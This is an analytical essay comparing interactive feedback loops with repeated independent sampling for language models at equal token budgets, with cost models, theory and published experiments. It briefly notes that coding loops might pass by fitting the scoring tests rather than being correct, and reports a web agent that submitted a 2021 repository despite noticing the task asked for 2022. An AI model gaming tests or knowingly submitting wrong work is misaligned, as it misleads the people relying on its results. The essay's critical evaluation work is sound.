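Another possibility is that the models ran with little or no reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that GPT-5 used 23 times as many tokens at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest. But a model that can't reason in private usually writes its working in the reply. In another published run, about using eye blinks to send the locations of bombs, the player wrote out its calculations before most of its questions and guesses, often at length. The low totals for Grok-4.1-fast and GPT-5-mini look more like brief replies after hidden reasoning. These were also the two best players, which makes it less likely that they ran with little or no reasoning.

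Token counts can easily omit hidden reasoning. In *Question with "Usage" in OpenAI compatibility*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Gemini 2.5 Pro listed 758 input tokens and 102 output tokens, but a total of 1,725. The missing 865 were presumably reasoning, so a program that used only the output field would have counted about a tenth of the tokens the model generated.

If the same share of tokens is missing under both protocols, r and k don't change, but the shares may differ. Suppose Grok-4.1-fast wrote 2,000 uncounted reasoning tokens in each attempt. If it also wrote 200 in each of 11 interactive rounds, r would be about 1.1 and one attempt would still be the right baseline. If it wrote 1,000 in each round, r would be 5.1 and the baseline should have had five attempts.

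The effect on the score could be small or very large. If every problem had p = 0.25, going from one attempt to five would raise the baseline from 25% to 76%. If half had p = 0.5 and the rest were impossible, it would rise from 25% to 48%. If a quarter were certain successes and the rest impossible, it would stay at 25%. The published token counts are therefore weak evidence that the two protocols had equal budgets for Grok-4.1-fast and GPT-5-mini. The counts for Kimi-k2, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-max are more plausible, at 1,700 to 2,000 tokens per attempt.

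### Input that the model reads again

Counting generated tokens, including reasoning, is a reasonable choice for single attempts. *LiveK12Bench* justifies it by noting that every generated token takes one pass through the model and is billed. Input is usually cheaper per token because the model can process many input tokens at once. But an interactive run may process far more input tokens than it generates, since the software normally resends the whole conversation every round.

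Suppose that a problem takes 200 tokens to state, and that a player generates 30 tokens in each of ten rounds. Ignoring the judge's one-word replies, it reads 200 tokens in the first round, 230 in the second and 470 in the tenth, or 3,350 in all. A single attempt reads the 200-token problem once and generates 250 tokens. The counting rule then determines k:

| Counting rule | Interactive run | One attempt | r | k* |
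|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens only | 300 | 250 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Generated tokens and all input | 3,650 | 450 | 8.1 | 8 |
| The same, with cached input at one tenth | 1,058 | 450 | 2.4 | 2 |

For n rounds with g generated tokens each and a problem of P tokens, the input is

$$nP+g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2} ,$$

so it grows with the square of the number of rounds. If the player took 20 rounds instead of ten, counting only generated tokens would give two attempts, and counting everything would give 23.

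The last row of the table allows for caching, where a provider stores its processing of the earlier conversation and fully processes only the new text in each round. In this example, 2,880 of the 3,350 input tokens are repeats, and the table assumes that each costs a tenth as much as a new token. The sampler's attempts also share a prompt, and if that prompt gets the same discount from the second attempt onward, the closest match is three attempts.

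Caching makes a large difference. In *TextQuests* (2025), which tested models on text adventure games, OpenAI's o3 read 471 million tokens and wrote 10 million when it played without clues. About 450 million of the input tokens came from the cache. Counting them in full would greatly exaggerate the cost, but ignoring them would leave out most of what the model read.

*Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) reports token counts for models that wrote logic programs either in one shot or as agents over many steps. On questions about pictures of simple shapes, GPT-5 generated 27,100 tokens per agent session and 18,492 per one-shot attempt, a ratio of 1.47. The agent also used 2.11 million input tokens, against 5,732 for the one-shot attempt, which raises the ratio to 88 when input is included. The closest-budget rule would therefore set k to 1 if only generated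 tokens count, and to 88 if input tokens count too.

The mathematics runs were much shorter, but input could still matter. If Qwen3-max generated all 15,803 of its tokens in 13 equal rounds, and each round's prompt included all the earlier text, the player would have read about 97,000 tokens for a 200-token problem. Counting this input at full weight would raise k from 8 to about 52. Caching or leaving the player's earlier working out of later prompts would lower that figure considerably.

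Measuring the budget in money avoids having to choose a weight for each kind of token, but prices change and differ between providers. The 52 problems came from *Humanity's Last Exam*, and Artificial Analysis' results page for that benchmark divides the cost per task into new input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answers. A similar breakdown for both protocols would let readers recompute k under whichever rule suited their purpose.

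### The judge and waiting time

Evaluators can reasonably leave out the judge's tokens when measuring how well a model uses help that is already available, such as a teacher's, but they should count them when the question is how to get the most correct answers from a fixed amount of computing. If the judge in the ten-round example generates 200 tokens of reasoning before each reply, it generates 2,000 in total, nearly seven times what the player writes. Counting generated tokens from both models would then raise k from 1 to 9, assuming that a simple comparison with the answer key is enough to check the independent attempts.

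Token count is also a poor measure of how long a user waits. At 50 tokens per second, one 250-token attempt takes five seconds, and eight attempts running at once take about as long. Ten interactive rounds of 30 tokens take six seconds to generate, but the player has to wait for the judge after each one. If every reply takes two seconds, the whole run takes 26 seconds. A sampler that stops at its first success loses some of the speed of running attempts at once, because it has to check one attempt, or one small batch, before starting the next.

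## Why feedback can buy more correct answers per token

Yue and colleagues give two reasons why independent attempts do worse on the same token budget. An early mistake can make the rest of a solution worthless, and every extra attempt has to be a complete solution, so the budget covers only a few. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, add that feedback provides information that a model can't get by thinking longer or sampling more. For mathematics, early mistakes are the most convincing of the three explanations, but they explain the difference only if a judge can check parts of a solution separately.

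### Early mistakes

Suppose that a solution has m steps, that the model gets each step right with probability q, and that a step costs c tokens to write. An independent attempt then costs mc tokens and succeeds with probability q^m. A sampler that makes attempts until one is right uses on average

$$\frac{mc}{q^m}$$

tokens per correct solution. Now let a judge check each step as soon as the model has written it, at a cost of v tokens per check. If a step is wrong, the model rewrites only that step. Each step takes 1/q tries on average, so a correct solution costs

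$$\frac{m(c+v)}{q} .$$

With q = 0.8, c = 50 and v = 25, a ten-step solution takes about 4,657 tokens with restarts and 938 with checks. Only 11% of the independent attempts get all ten steps right, and an attempt that goes wrong at step two still uses tokens on the remaining eight. A two-step solution takes 156 tokens with restarts and 188 with checks, because a failed attempt wastes few tokens and the checks add more.

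The two costs are equal when

$$m-1=\frac{\ln(1+v/c)}{\ln(1/q)} ,$$

which gives a break-even length of about 2.8 steps in this example. The table shows how the length changes with the model's reliability and the price of a check.

| Chance that a step is right | Check costs 10% of a step | Check costs 50% of a step | Check costs as much as a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
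| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 41.3 | 70.0 |

If a model rarely makes mistakes, checks therefore save tokens only on long problems. A model that corrects its own mistakes also has a higher effective q, so it gains less from a judge. Because the token matching excludes the judge's tokens, v includes only the tokens in the player's question.

The model also predicts the size of the gap at a matched budget. The cost ratio r is (1 + v/c)/q, or 1.875 in the example, for any number of steps. The closest-budget rule then gives the sampler two attempts. It scores 0.87 on two-step problems, 0.55 on five-step problems and 0.20 on ten-step problems, while the checked run always succeeds eventually. If some problems can't be solved under either protocol, both scores fall in the same proportion, so the relative gap stays the same. Solutions of three to five steps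 give relative gaps of 24% to 45%, within the range that Yue and colleagues report if their percentages are relative. Many other values of q, c and v would fit equally well, so this shows only that early mistakes could produce a gap of that size.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, that the judge is always right and that each step can be checked separately. It also assumes equal steps, which is unrealistic. The seven-round run about lists of numbers had two stages, finding the rule and then counting the lists. Suppose finding the rule takes 50 tokens and succeeds 20% of the time, while counting takes 150 tokens and succeeds 95% of the time. Restarts then use 1,053 tokens and checks use 559, even though there are only two steps. If the success rates were swapped, restarts would use the same number of tokens, but checks would use 954. Checks save the most when the step most likely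 to fail uses few tokens and comes early.

### What a reply changes

Independent attempts all come from the same distribution, because the model and the prompt don't change. Suppose a model considers five possible rules, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, and the last one is correct. Five independent attempts include the correct rule 23% of the time. If the model instead drops each rule the judge rejects, it finds the correct one within five attempts.

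This kind of elimination helps much less when the guesses are spread evenly. With 30 equally likely answers, eight independent guesses include the right one 24% of the time, and eight different guesses include it 27% of the time. Rejecting one candidate at a time is therefore mainly useful when the model strongly favours a wrong answer. A question that rules out many candidates at once can help far more.

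Li and Shi make a more general argument from information theory. Let A* be the correct answer, Θ the model's weights, X the prompt, A the model's answer and R its own critique of that answer. The model produces A from Θ and X, then R from A. Processing can't add information about A*, so

$$I(A^*;R)\le I(A^*;(\Theta,X)) ,$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Repeated sampling has a different limit, since even a perfect checker can only choose among the candidates the model has written. A failed test or a search result, E, comes from outside the model, so I(A*;(R,E)) can exceed the bound.

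They caution that the inequality limits information, not the quality a model can achieve, so they rely on experiments, mainly on coding tasks where models with test feedback kept improving after best-of-N had levelled off. They add that interaction is limited by what the feedback exposes and how well the model can act on it.

The first caution is especially important in mathematics. The problem statement already determines the answer, so the right-hand side of the inequality is as large as it can be and the inequality rules out nothing. A model fails on such a problem because it can't work out the answer with the computation available. A one-word reply from the judge can save the model a proof that would have taken thousands of tokens. The information argument applies much better to the situation puzzles, where the prompt leaves out necessary facts, or to code with an incomplete specification.

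Li and Shi also propose a "coverage principle", which holds that feedback helps only as far as its source can observe the fault. A linter, which inspects code without running it, can't detect a bug that appears only when the code runs. In the mathematics test, the judge is best able to check claims that appear in its reference solution.

### Budgets that pay for few attempts

In the ten-step example, it matters a lot that the budget covers only a few complete attempts. A budget of 938 tokens covers one 500-token attempt and leaves 438 tokens unused, so the sampler succeeds 11% of the time. With checks, the same budget covers 12 tries at individual steps, which is enough to complete all ten steps 56% of the time.

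With interpolation, the sampler would average 1.875 attempts and score 19%, so the restriction to whole attempts explains about 8 of the 45 points between the protocols. The closest-budget rule removes this loss by rounding up to two attempts, which score 20%. Most of the difference comes from the low success rate of each attempt. The sampler would need seven attempts, or 3,500 tokens, to reach 55%.

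### What theorists have proved

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies process verifiers, programs that check whether a partial text can still become a valid complete one. In its simplest example, a generator writes D binary digits at random, and only the string of all zeros is valid. Generating complete strings until one is valid takes D·2^D calls to the generator on average. Checking each digit as it is written, and redrawing it if it is wrong, takes 2D calls on average. For ten digits, that is 10,240 calls against 20. This example is the step model with q = 1/2 and checks left out of the count.

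Some tasks are also provably infeasible without a process verifier. In one, any algorithm without it needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average. Another is NP-hard, even though a finished string is easy to check. These tasks were built to be difficult, so they show how much a process verifier can help but give little evidence of how much it usually does.

A process verifier also helps more than a judge that only reports whether a claim is true, because a player could collect many confirmed claims that bring it no closer to an answer. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) notes that its result is most relevant when the verifier tests for progress as well as logic.

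Their result assumes a generator that writes a correct next step with probability at least α whenever the earlier steps are correct. Its chance of getting all L steps right may be only α^L. They proved that a learned verifier can turn it into a reliable system that samples new versions of a step until the verifier accepts one, and answers "I don't know" after too many failures. The number of tries allowed per step grows like 1/α times a logarithmic term. The condition on α is demanding because the generator must have a reasonable chance at every step. If the model almost never gets one step right, checking the others won't solve the problem.

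The checks don't have to come from someone with the answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99% accuracy per move, an unchecked attempt has essentially no chance. They sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first to lead every other answer by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

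$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k} .$$

With p = 0.99, requiring a lead of four votes takes about four samples per move and gives a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error. The system did so. The method needs steps small enough that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. These steps are given in advance in the Towers of Hanoi, but finding useful steps is a large part of solving a hard mathematics problem.

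### Unreliable checks

In the ten-step example, if the judge accepts 10% of wrong steps, about 78% of finished solutions are correct. If the model starts again whenever the final answer is wrong, a correct solution takes about 1,171 tokens, up from 938 with a perfect judge. If the judge instead rejects 10% of correct steps, a correct solution takes 1,042. Restarting without the judge would use fewer tokens only if the judge missed nearly four in five wrong steps. Feedback can therefore save tokens on long solutions even when the judge is fairly poor, but on solutions of three or four steps a modest error rate could remove the advantage.

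Balcan and colleagues likewise argue that accepting a wrong step is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, because the model then builds on the mistake, whereas it can try again after a false rejection.

Some evidence suggests that narrow checks are more reliable than broad ones. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging whether one proposed error was real, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A player that asks about one specific claim may therefore get a more reliable reply than one that submits a long argument.

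*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) showed that small errors can add up when the checker gives scores instead of verdicts. In one example, responses are strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and any string without a *c* is valid. If the checker's scores are exact except for being 10% too high when the last letter is *a*, a sampler that follows them writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, that makes about 238 more *a*'s than expected, almost five standard deviations, but every string is still valid. These errors matter if the goal is to sample from a particular distribution, as in the paper, but are harmless if the goal is one correct answer.

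Their second example is more worrying for interaction. The response is a string of zeros and ones, more ones are better, and the checker's score arrives one step late. An ideal sampler would write a one 73% of the time. A sampler that only moves forward gets no guidance on the digit it is choosing, so it writes a one half the time. A sampler that can go back could do better, because the late score shows whether the previous digit was good. Similarly, a judge's "no" can reveal a mistake that the player made several steps earlier.

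Rohatgi and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm that sometimes deletes the last piece of text at random. They proved that it comes close to the target distribution if the scores are right to within a constant factor and the check of the complete response is exact. The computation it needs grows roughly with the cube of the response's length, or with the square after an improvement. With perfect checks, as in the step model, computation grows only in proportion to length. If q = 0.8 and constant factors are ignored, an algorithm with quadratic growth would start to beat restarts at about 11 steps instead of three. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benefits in their experiments required extra computation, which a comparison at a fixed budget has to include.

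*Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that keeps the part of a video that has passed a check and regenerates the rest. Its advantage grew with task length and persisted with noisy checks, but the method fell back to ordinary sampling as the checks became less informative.

### Repeated mistakes and bad starts

The step model assumes that a second try at a step is as likely to succeed as the first. Botta and colleagues found a clear exception with a small model trained to write balanced brackets. They collected valid partial strings after which the model had made a mistake. When the model continued from these strings, it completed about 33% correctly. Deleting one character before continuing raised this to 37%, and deleting eight raised it to 79%. A correct partial solution can be a bad place to continue from, and a judge that only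 checks whether each step is correct won't detect this.

Failed attempts in the prompt can also make later attempts worse, a problem that independent attempts avoid. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that seeing failed attempts lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The models tended to make errors similar in structure to the ones they had seen, and external feedback didn't eliminate the effect.

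An effect of that size would be small in the ten-step example. If a retry succeeds with probability s, each step takes 1 + (1 − q)/s tries on average. Lowering s from 0.8 to 0.64, a 20% drop, raises the average total from 938 to 984 tokens. Restarting uses fewer tokens only when s falls below about 4%. s could be that low at a step where the model has a firm misconception, because it might make the same mistake on every retry. A fresh attempt could take a route that avoids the step.

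A false rejection can also do more harm than requiring one extra try. Balcan and colleagues constructed a generator that, after the verifier rejects a correct step, often proposes one particular wrong step. If the verifier was trained only on examples without false rejections, its training data probably didn't include that wrong step, and it may accept it.

Meyerson and colleagues limited such effects by making a fresh call for each move, with only the information needed for that move. This is hard to do in the mathematics protocol because the player runs at temperature 0, so the next try can differ only if the prompt still contains the rejected claim or some record of it.

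## Experiments in which interaction wins at equal budgets

Li and Shi tested their information argument on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They capped the tokens per task at 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 and compared four ways of using them. In the first, the model reasoned for longer before writing its program. In the second, it wrote several independent programs and the best was chosen using the scoring tests, so the score equals pass@N. The other two methods were interactive. In the single-agent loop, one model wrote a program, read the output of any failing test and revised the program. In the proposer-reviewer loop, one call wrote programs and another used the test output to find the fault.

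| Token cap | Longer reasoning | Best-of-N | Single-agent loop | Proposer-reviewer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| 20,000 | 73.3% | 86.7% | 97.8% | 100% |

The reasoning scores come from one run and the others are averages of three.

### Why the lead changes

At 1,000 tokens, sampling is 18 points ahead of the better loop, but at 5,000 both loops have overtaken it. This is probably because feedback can't help a loop until it has had enough tokens to write a complete program, examine the failure and write a second program. With the 20,000-token cap, the proposer-reviewer loop wrote 1,029 tokens per task on average and the single-agent loop 1,431, so a cap of 1,000 would have cut many of these runs short. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) reported a similar disadvantage at small budgets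 with older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Sampling improves slowly at larger budgets if a few tasks are very hard to solve in a single attempt. Suppose the model always solves ten of the 15 tasks, solves three others on 20% of attempts and solves the last two on 1%. One attempt per task then solves 10.6 tasks on average and 15 attempts solve 13.2, close to the scores Li and Shi measured for single programs and for best-of-N at the highest cap. Each of the last two tasks would need 69 attempts for an even chance of being solved, or about 97,000 tokens if each attempt used 1,406 tokens, as a single program did in one of their runs. A loop that repaired a failing program half the time in each round would fix 94% of the failures within four rounds.

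Li and Shi call 86.7% the ceiling for best-of-N. This seems premature, because the score rose nine points between the last two budgets and might have kept rising.

The suite also has only 15 tasks. At 20,000 tokens, sampling solved 13 of them in each of its three runs, and the proposer-reviewer loop solved all 15. If the two methods were equally good, a split of two tasks to none would occur half the time. The repeated runs make luck on these tasks a less likely explanation for the gap, but they don't show how the methods would compare on other tasks. The case against longer reasoning is weaker still, because dividing the tokens differently between thinking and writing raised its score to 13 of 15, the same as sampling's best.

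The budgets were caps, so the methods didn't necessarily use equal numbers of tokens. The loops stopped when the tests passed and on average used less than a tenth of the largest cap. The same tests guided and scored the loops, so a revision could succeed by fitting those tests without being correct in general. Best-of-N also used the tests, but only to choose among finished programs. One of the two authors works for a company that makes AI agents and so has an interest in the result.

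Li and Shi repeated the proposer-reviewer experiment on 32 new tasks, and the loop raised the number solved from 29 to all 32. It also raised the scores of two other models on the original suite, Qwen3-235B from 71.1% to 93.3% and GPT-5 from 80.0% to 100%. These gains are measured against each model's first program, so they show that the loop fixes failures but not that it does better than more sampling.

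### A larger and easier suite

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) compared a loop with sampling on HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues introduced with Codex. In the loop, the model wrote a program and could then correct it up to four times after reading the error message. In sampling, the model wrote five independent programs. The token totals cover the whole benchmark and include input tokens.

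| Model | Loop | Tokens | Pass@5 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |

Arimbur concludes that the loop is always more token-efficient and that its advantage grows with the model's ability. But most of the saving probably comes from stopping early, since the loop ended at its first success while the sampler generated all five programs for every problem.

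Llama 3.3 70B solved 82.9% of the problems on its first try in the loop. If it did as well on its first try when sampling, a sampler that also stopped at its first success would need at most 1.7 attempts per problem on average, or about 78,000 tokens in total, which is less than the loop used. The same calculation gives about 101,000 tokens for Scout, 66,000 for Qwen3 and 101,000 for the 8B model, all below the loop's totals.

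The loop still solved four more problems than the sampler with Llama 3.3 70B, and six more with Scout. With early stopping, however, Llama 3.3 70B could have used the same 112,000 tokens to make about nine attempts at each problem it hadn't solved, and some might have succeeded. The loop also ran at temperature 0 and the sampler at 0.8. I therefore count this as a win for interaction at five tries per problem, but not clearly at equal token budgets.

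### Dividing the budget within a loop

A loop's score also depends on how it divides its tokens. Li and Shi gave the proposer-reviewer loop 10,000 tokens per task and tried nine ways of dividing that budget among writing programs, running them and reviewing the results.

| Share for writing programs | Tasks solved out of 15 | Mean tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 3,101 |
| 50% | 14 | 2,697 |
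| 40% (two versions) | 12 in each | 4,025 and 4,388 |
| 33% | 10 | 4,845 |
| 25% | 6 | 7,485 |
| 20% | 2 | 8,771 |
| 10% (two versions) | 1 in each | 9,383 in each |

The loops with the smallest share of tokens for writing programs solved the fewest tasks and used the most tokens overall. A program that breaks off halfway fails its tests however good the review is, and the loop then keeps spending tokens on further rounds. When writing got 10% of the tokens, it made no difference whether most of the rest went to running programs or to reviewing them.

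With a 10% share, which is 1,000 tokens, the loop solved only one task. Yet in the main experiment, the same kind of loop solved about nine tasks with a total budget of 1,000 tokens. The limits must have worked differently in the two experiments, perhaps because the software rationed tokens per call. The sweep is good evidence that dividing a budget badly can make a loop worse than a single attempt, but the percentages may not apply to other systems.

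### What the reviewer can observe

Li and Shi's coverage principle is that feedback helps only to the extent that its source can observe the fault. To test it, they kept the tasks and the model the same and gave the reviewer either the program alone, the program with a linter's report, or the program with the output of a failing test.

| Reviewer's information | Solved before review | Solved after review | Mean iterations | Tokens per task |
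|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 10 | 13 | 2.07 | about 7,100 |
| Program and linter report | 11 | 13 | 2.07 | about 7,100 |
| Program and test output | 11 | 14 | 1.53 | 2,643 |

The faults were logic errors that appeared only when the program ran, so the linter could not report anything useful. The final scores are weak evidence for the principle, since they differ by only one task and reading the program alone fixed as many failures as running the tests. The difference in cost is more convincing, because a reviewer with only the source code has to guess what went wrong, which a failing test would show. Li and Shi have not yet tested faults that a linter can detect.

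The effect was clearer with slides and scientific figures. One reviewer received exact measurements of the boxes and overlaps in the layout, and the other was a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) looking at a screenshot. With measurements, layout defects fell from 1.25 to 0.33 per slide and from 0.57 to 0.15 per figure. With screenshots, slides got worse and figures did not improve. The screenshots cut off anything that ran over the edge, and some overlaps were too small for the model to notice. On another set of 15 figures, a screenshot judge rated 14 perfect, but the measuring tool found only three without defects.

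The measuring tool also scored the results, so the reviewer that used it had an advantage, but that can't explain why the screenshot reviewer made slides worse. The experiment compares sources of feedback and doesn't show whether independent attempts would have done as well with the same number of tokens.

Experiments with error messages also support the principle. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on HumanEval. The models repaired 50% to 67% of name errors, where a program uses a variable or function that it never defined, but only 4% to 24% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong result. The message for a name error identifies the missing name, while the message for an assertion error may show only that the output was 3 and should have been 5. Arimbur found the same order with larger models, which repaired about 77%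 of name errors and 45% of assertion errors.

Some of these errors may be easier to fix, with or without a message. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of models that write programs to control robots, controlled for this by giving some models feedback about a different failure. They recovered about as often as models with matching feedback, and fixed guidance about the task worked about as well. The gain over resampling seems to have come from general advice that the model could have had before its first attempt. Li and Shi's comparison has no condition with mismatched feedback, so general advice could account for part of that improvement too.

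### Web tasks

A web agent, a model that operates a browser, often can't answer a question from what it has already seen. If a user asks for the best available hotel, the reviews and free dates may be on pages the agent hasn't opened, and thinking longer about the first hotel won't show whether another is better.

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, tested whether such an agent should use extra tokens to act more or think more. They used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, on 62 tasks from WebArena, which has working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. At each step, the agent saw the current page and chose an action, such as clicking, typing or going back. It could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need about six. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it completed 23.8% of the tasks.

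They then extended this agent in three ways:

- To get more interaction, they prompted the agent to look at the page and think again whenever it said it had finished. It could then confirm its answer or continue working.
- To get more reasoning, they told it to wait and think again before each action, between one and four times.
- For best-of-n, they sampled three, five or seven possible actions at each step and took the most common one.

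Repeated checking raised the success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. With a similar number of tokens, longer reasoning and best-of-n each raised it by less than three percentage points. Longer reasoning levelled off at about 26%, and best-of-n used the most tokens for the smallest improvement.

The agent changed its action about 25% of the time after the first check, compared with 15% when it had to think longer before acting. In one task, it had to change an address in an address book, but it stopped once the page displayed the correct address. After the prompt, it identified the remaining step, which was to click the button to modify the entry. Some of the benefit therefore comes from rereading the task rather than from new information.

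The prompt to check again didn't indicate whether the agent's answer was right, so any new information came from pages that an ordinary user could also open. This makes the result especially relevant to interaction without a judge. But the gains are small. When Shen and colleagues applied each method once and averaged three runs, checking scored 26.1%, best-of-n 25.0% and longer reasoning 24.8%. The lead over best-of-n amounts to about two successes in 186 runs, so most of the evidence for checking comes from the larger budgets.

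The experiment's best-of-n also isn't pass@k. The agent voted on one action at a time within a single run, and the most common action can be wrong at every step. Three complete runs, each with a 23.8% success rate, could together solve between 23.8% of the tasks, if they all solved the same ones, and 71%, if no two solved the same task. The experiment supports acting more rather than thinking or voting more at each step, but it doesn't show whether one long run solves more tasks than several fresh ones.

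### Using the replies

Interaction did best in these experiments when the feedback identified the actual fault and the budget allowed several rounds. The model must also act on the feedback, which it often fails to do. Every model McAndrews tested failed two HumanEval problems because the models kept using the same nonexistent name, even though the error message identified it each time. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found resistance to external feedback in much larger models too, and changing how they sampled answers helped only a little. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), small models did worse with feedback than with fresh attempts.

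Extra rounds can also do harm. McAndrews found that when a loop kept revising programs after they had passed, almost every round broke more programs than it fixed. The loop can stop once a program passes, but the web agent had no such signal, and too many checks made it replace correct answers with wrong ones.

Training can help an agent use longer runs if it starts with short ones. Shen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with a fixed limit of 10 steps, a fixed limit of 30, or a limit that rose from 10 to 30, and tested it on 427 tasks on mostly live websites. Without this training, the model completed 55.8% of the tasks. Training with a fixed limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1%, but a fixed limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2% because the agent drifted into aimless exploration. With the rising limit, the agent completed 64.8%.

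In one task, the trained agent had to find the baking temperature for an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. A pop-up blocked the first recipe and the second gave no temperature, so the agent returned to the list and found a third that met the conditions. Earlier in training, it had kept retrying the first recipe. But the trained agent could still ignore evidence it had noticed. When a task asked for a code repository from 2022, it noted that the one it had found was from 2021 but submitted it anyway.

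## Experiments in which independent attempts win

Li and Shi's coding loops overtook sampling as the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues found the opposite crossover on Humanity's Last Exam, where one long run did better at small budgets and ten shorter runs did better above about 219,000 tokens. But the model could revise its answer within each of the ten runs, so the result supports starting afresh but not removing interaction.

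### One long run or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks for this comparison:

- Humanity's Last Exam, without the multiple-choice questions, because a model that can resubmit could guess its way through those
- HealthBench Hard, a set of medical conversations in which a judge model marks the replies against doctors' rubrics
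- FrontierMath, here 12 public problems in advanced mathematics with answers that a program can check
- TerminalBench, a set of tasks on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects

The models could run code on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro but had no tools on the other two.

Each run allowed up to 999 submissions. After each one, the software prompted the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. Each model made ten runs per task, five with oracle feedback on its submissions and five without. The token budget covered the model's input, reasoning and output tokens, but not the judge's tokens. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older part and continued from the summary, so a run could become much longer than the model's context window.

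To get the ten-run scores, McFadyen and colleagues cut the recorded runs off after a tenth of the budget instead of making new, shorter runs. A model told that it had only a tenth of the tokens might have used them differently.

| Benchmark | Total budget | Solved with one run | Solved with ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
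| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23 to 30 million |

The FrontierMath gain is tiny. Six models and 12 problems make 72 combinations, so 0.028 amounts to two extra solutions.

On FrontierMath, ten runs of one million tokens each together solved 65.3% of the problems, compared with 62.5% for one run of ten million. Raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million increased the share that a single run solved by 11.7 points on average, so a one-million-token run solved about 51%. The restarts made up for what each run lost by stopping early and added only 2.8 points more.

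Ten runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models scored lower with ten runs than with one, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. With only six models, these trends are uncertain. If release date made no difference, a trend at least as strong as the one on TerminalBench would appear about 6% of the time, and one at least as strong as that on Humanity's Last Exam about 27%. Newer models also solve more tasks in one run, which leaves fewer for restarts to add. On FrontierMath, a more direct explanation is that the two oldest models levelled off early while most of the later ones kept finding solutions at larger budgets, so a newer model loses more when its runs are cut short.

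### What the ten-run scores count

The ten runs include the five with oracle feedback. McFadyen and colleagues pooled them with the others because a run's first submission comes before any feedback. However, the score also counts later submissions, which feedback can improve. If a run solves a question 20% of the time with feedback and 5% without, five runs of each kind have a 75% chance of solving it between them, compared with 40% for ten runs without feedback. The pooled scores therefore don't show what ten runs would achieve without a judge.

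The single-run score is also an average over both conditions. On Humanity's Last Exam, 49.5% of the full-length runs with feedback ended in a correct answer. The ten pooled runs lead these by about 11 points, compared with the 19-point lead in the table.

A run counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model later abandons that answer. McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback by counting only the first submission or only the last. This lowered the scores on most benchmarks, particularly HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The comparison between one run and ten had the same result under all three rules.

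The HealthBench result is the least convincing of the five. Replies earn partial credit, so McFadyen and colleagues called a run successful if its best submission cleared the median score of 0.38. A single run therefore succeeds about half the time by construction. The judge's errors are a bigger problem. McFadyen and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of two stronger models, on replies where those two models roughly agreed, and found errors with a standard deviation of 0.239. They argue that these errors cancel out because the judge scores too high about as often as too low.

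That is true of an average score, but not of a test that needs only one success in ten. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a reply whose true score is 0.2 passes the threshold by mistake about 23% of the time. If the errors were also independent, at least one of ten such replies would pass 92% of the time. The errors tend to cluster on the same conversations, which weakens the effect, but some of the rise from 0.501 to 0.784 is probably noise.

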